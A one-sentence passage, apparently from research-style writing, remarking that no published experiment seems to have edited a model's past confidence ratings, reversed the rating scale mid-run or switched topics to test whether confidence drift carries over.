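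No published experiment seems to have edited a model's past confidence ratings, reversed the scale partway through a run or changed the topic to see whether the drift carries over.
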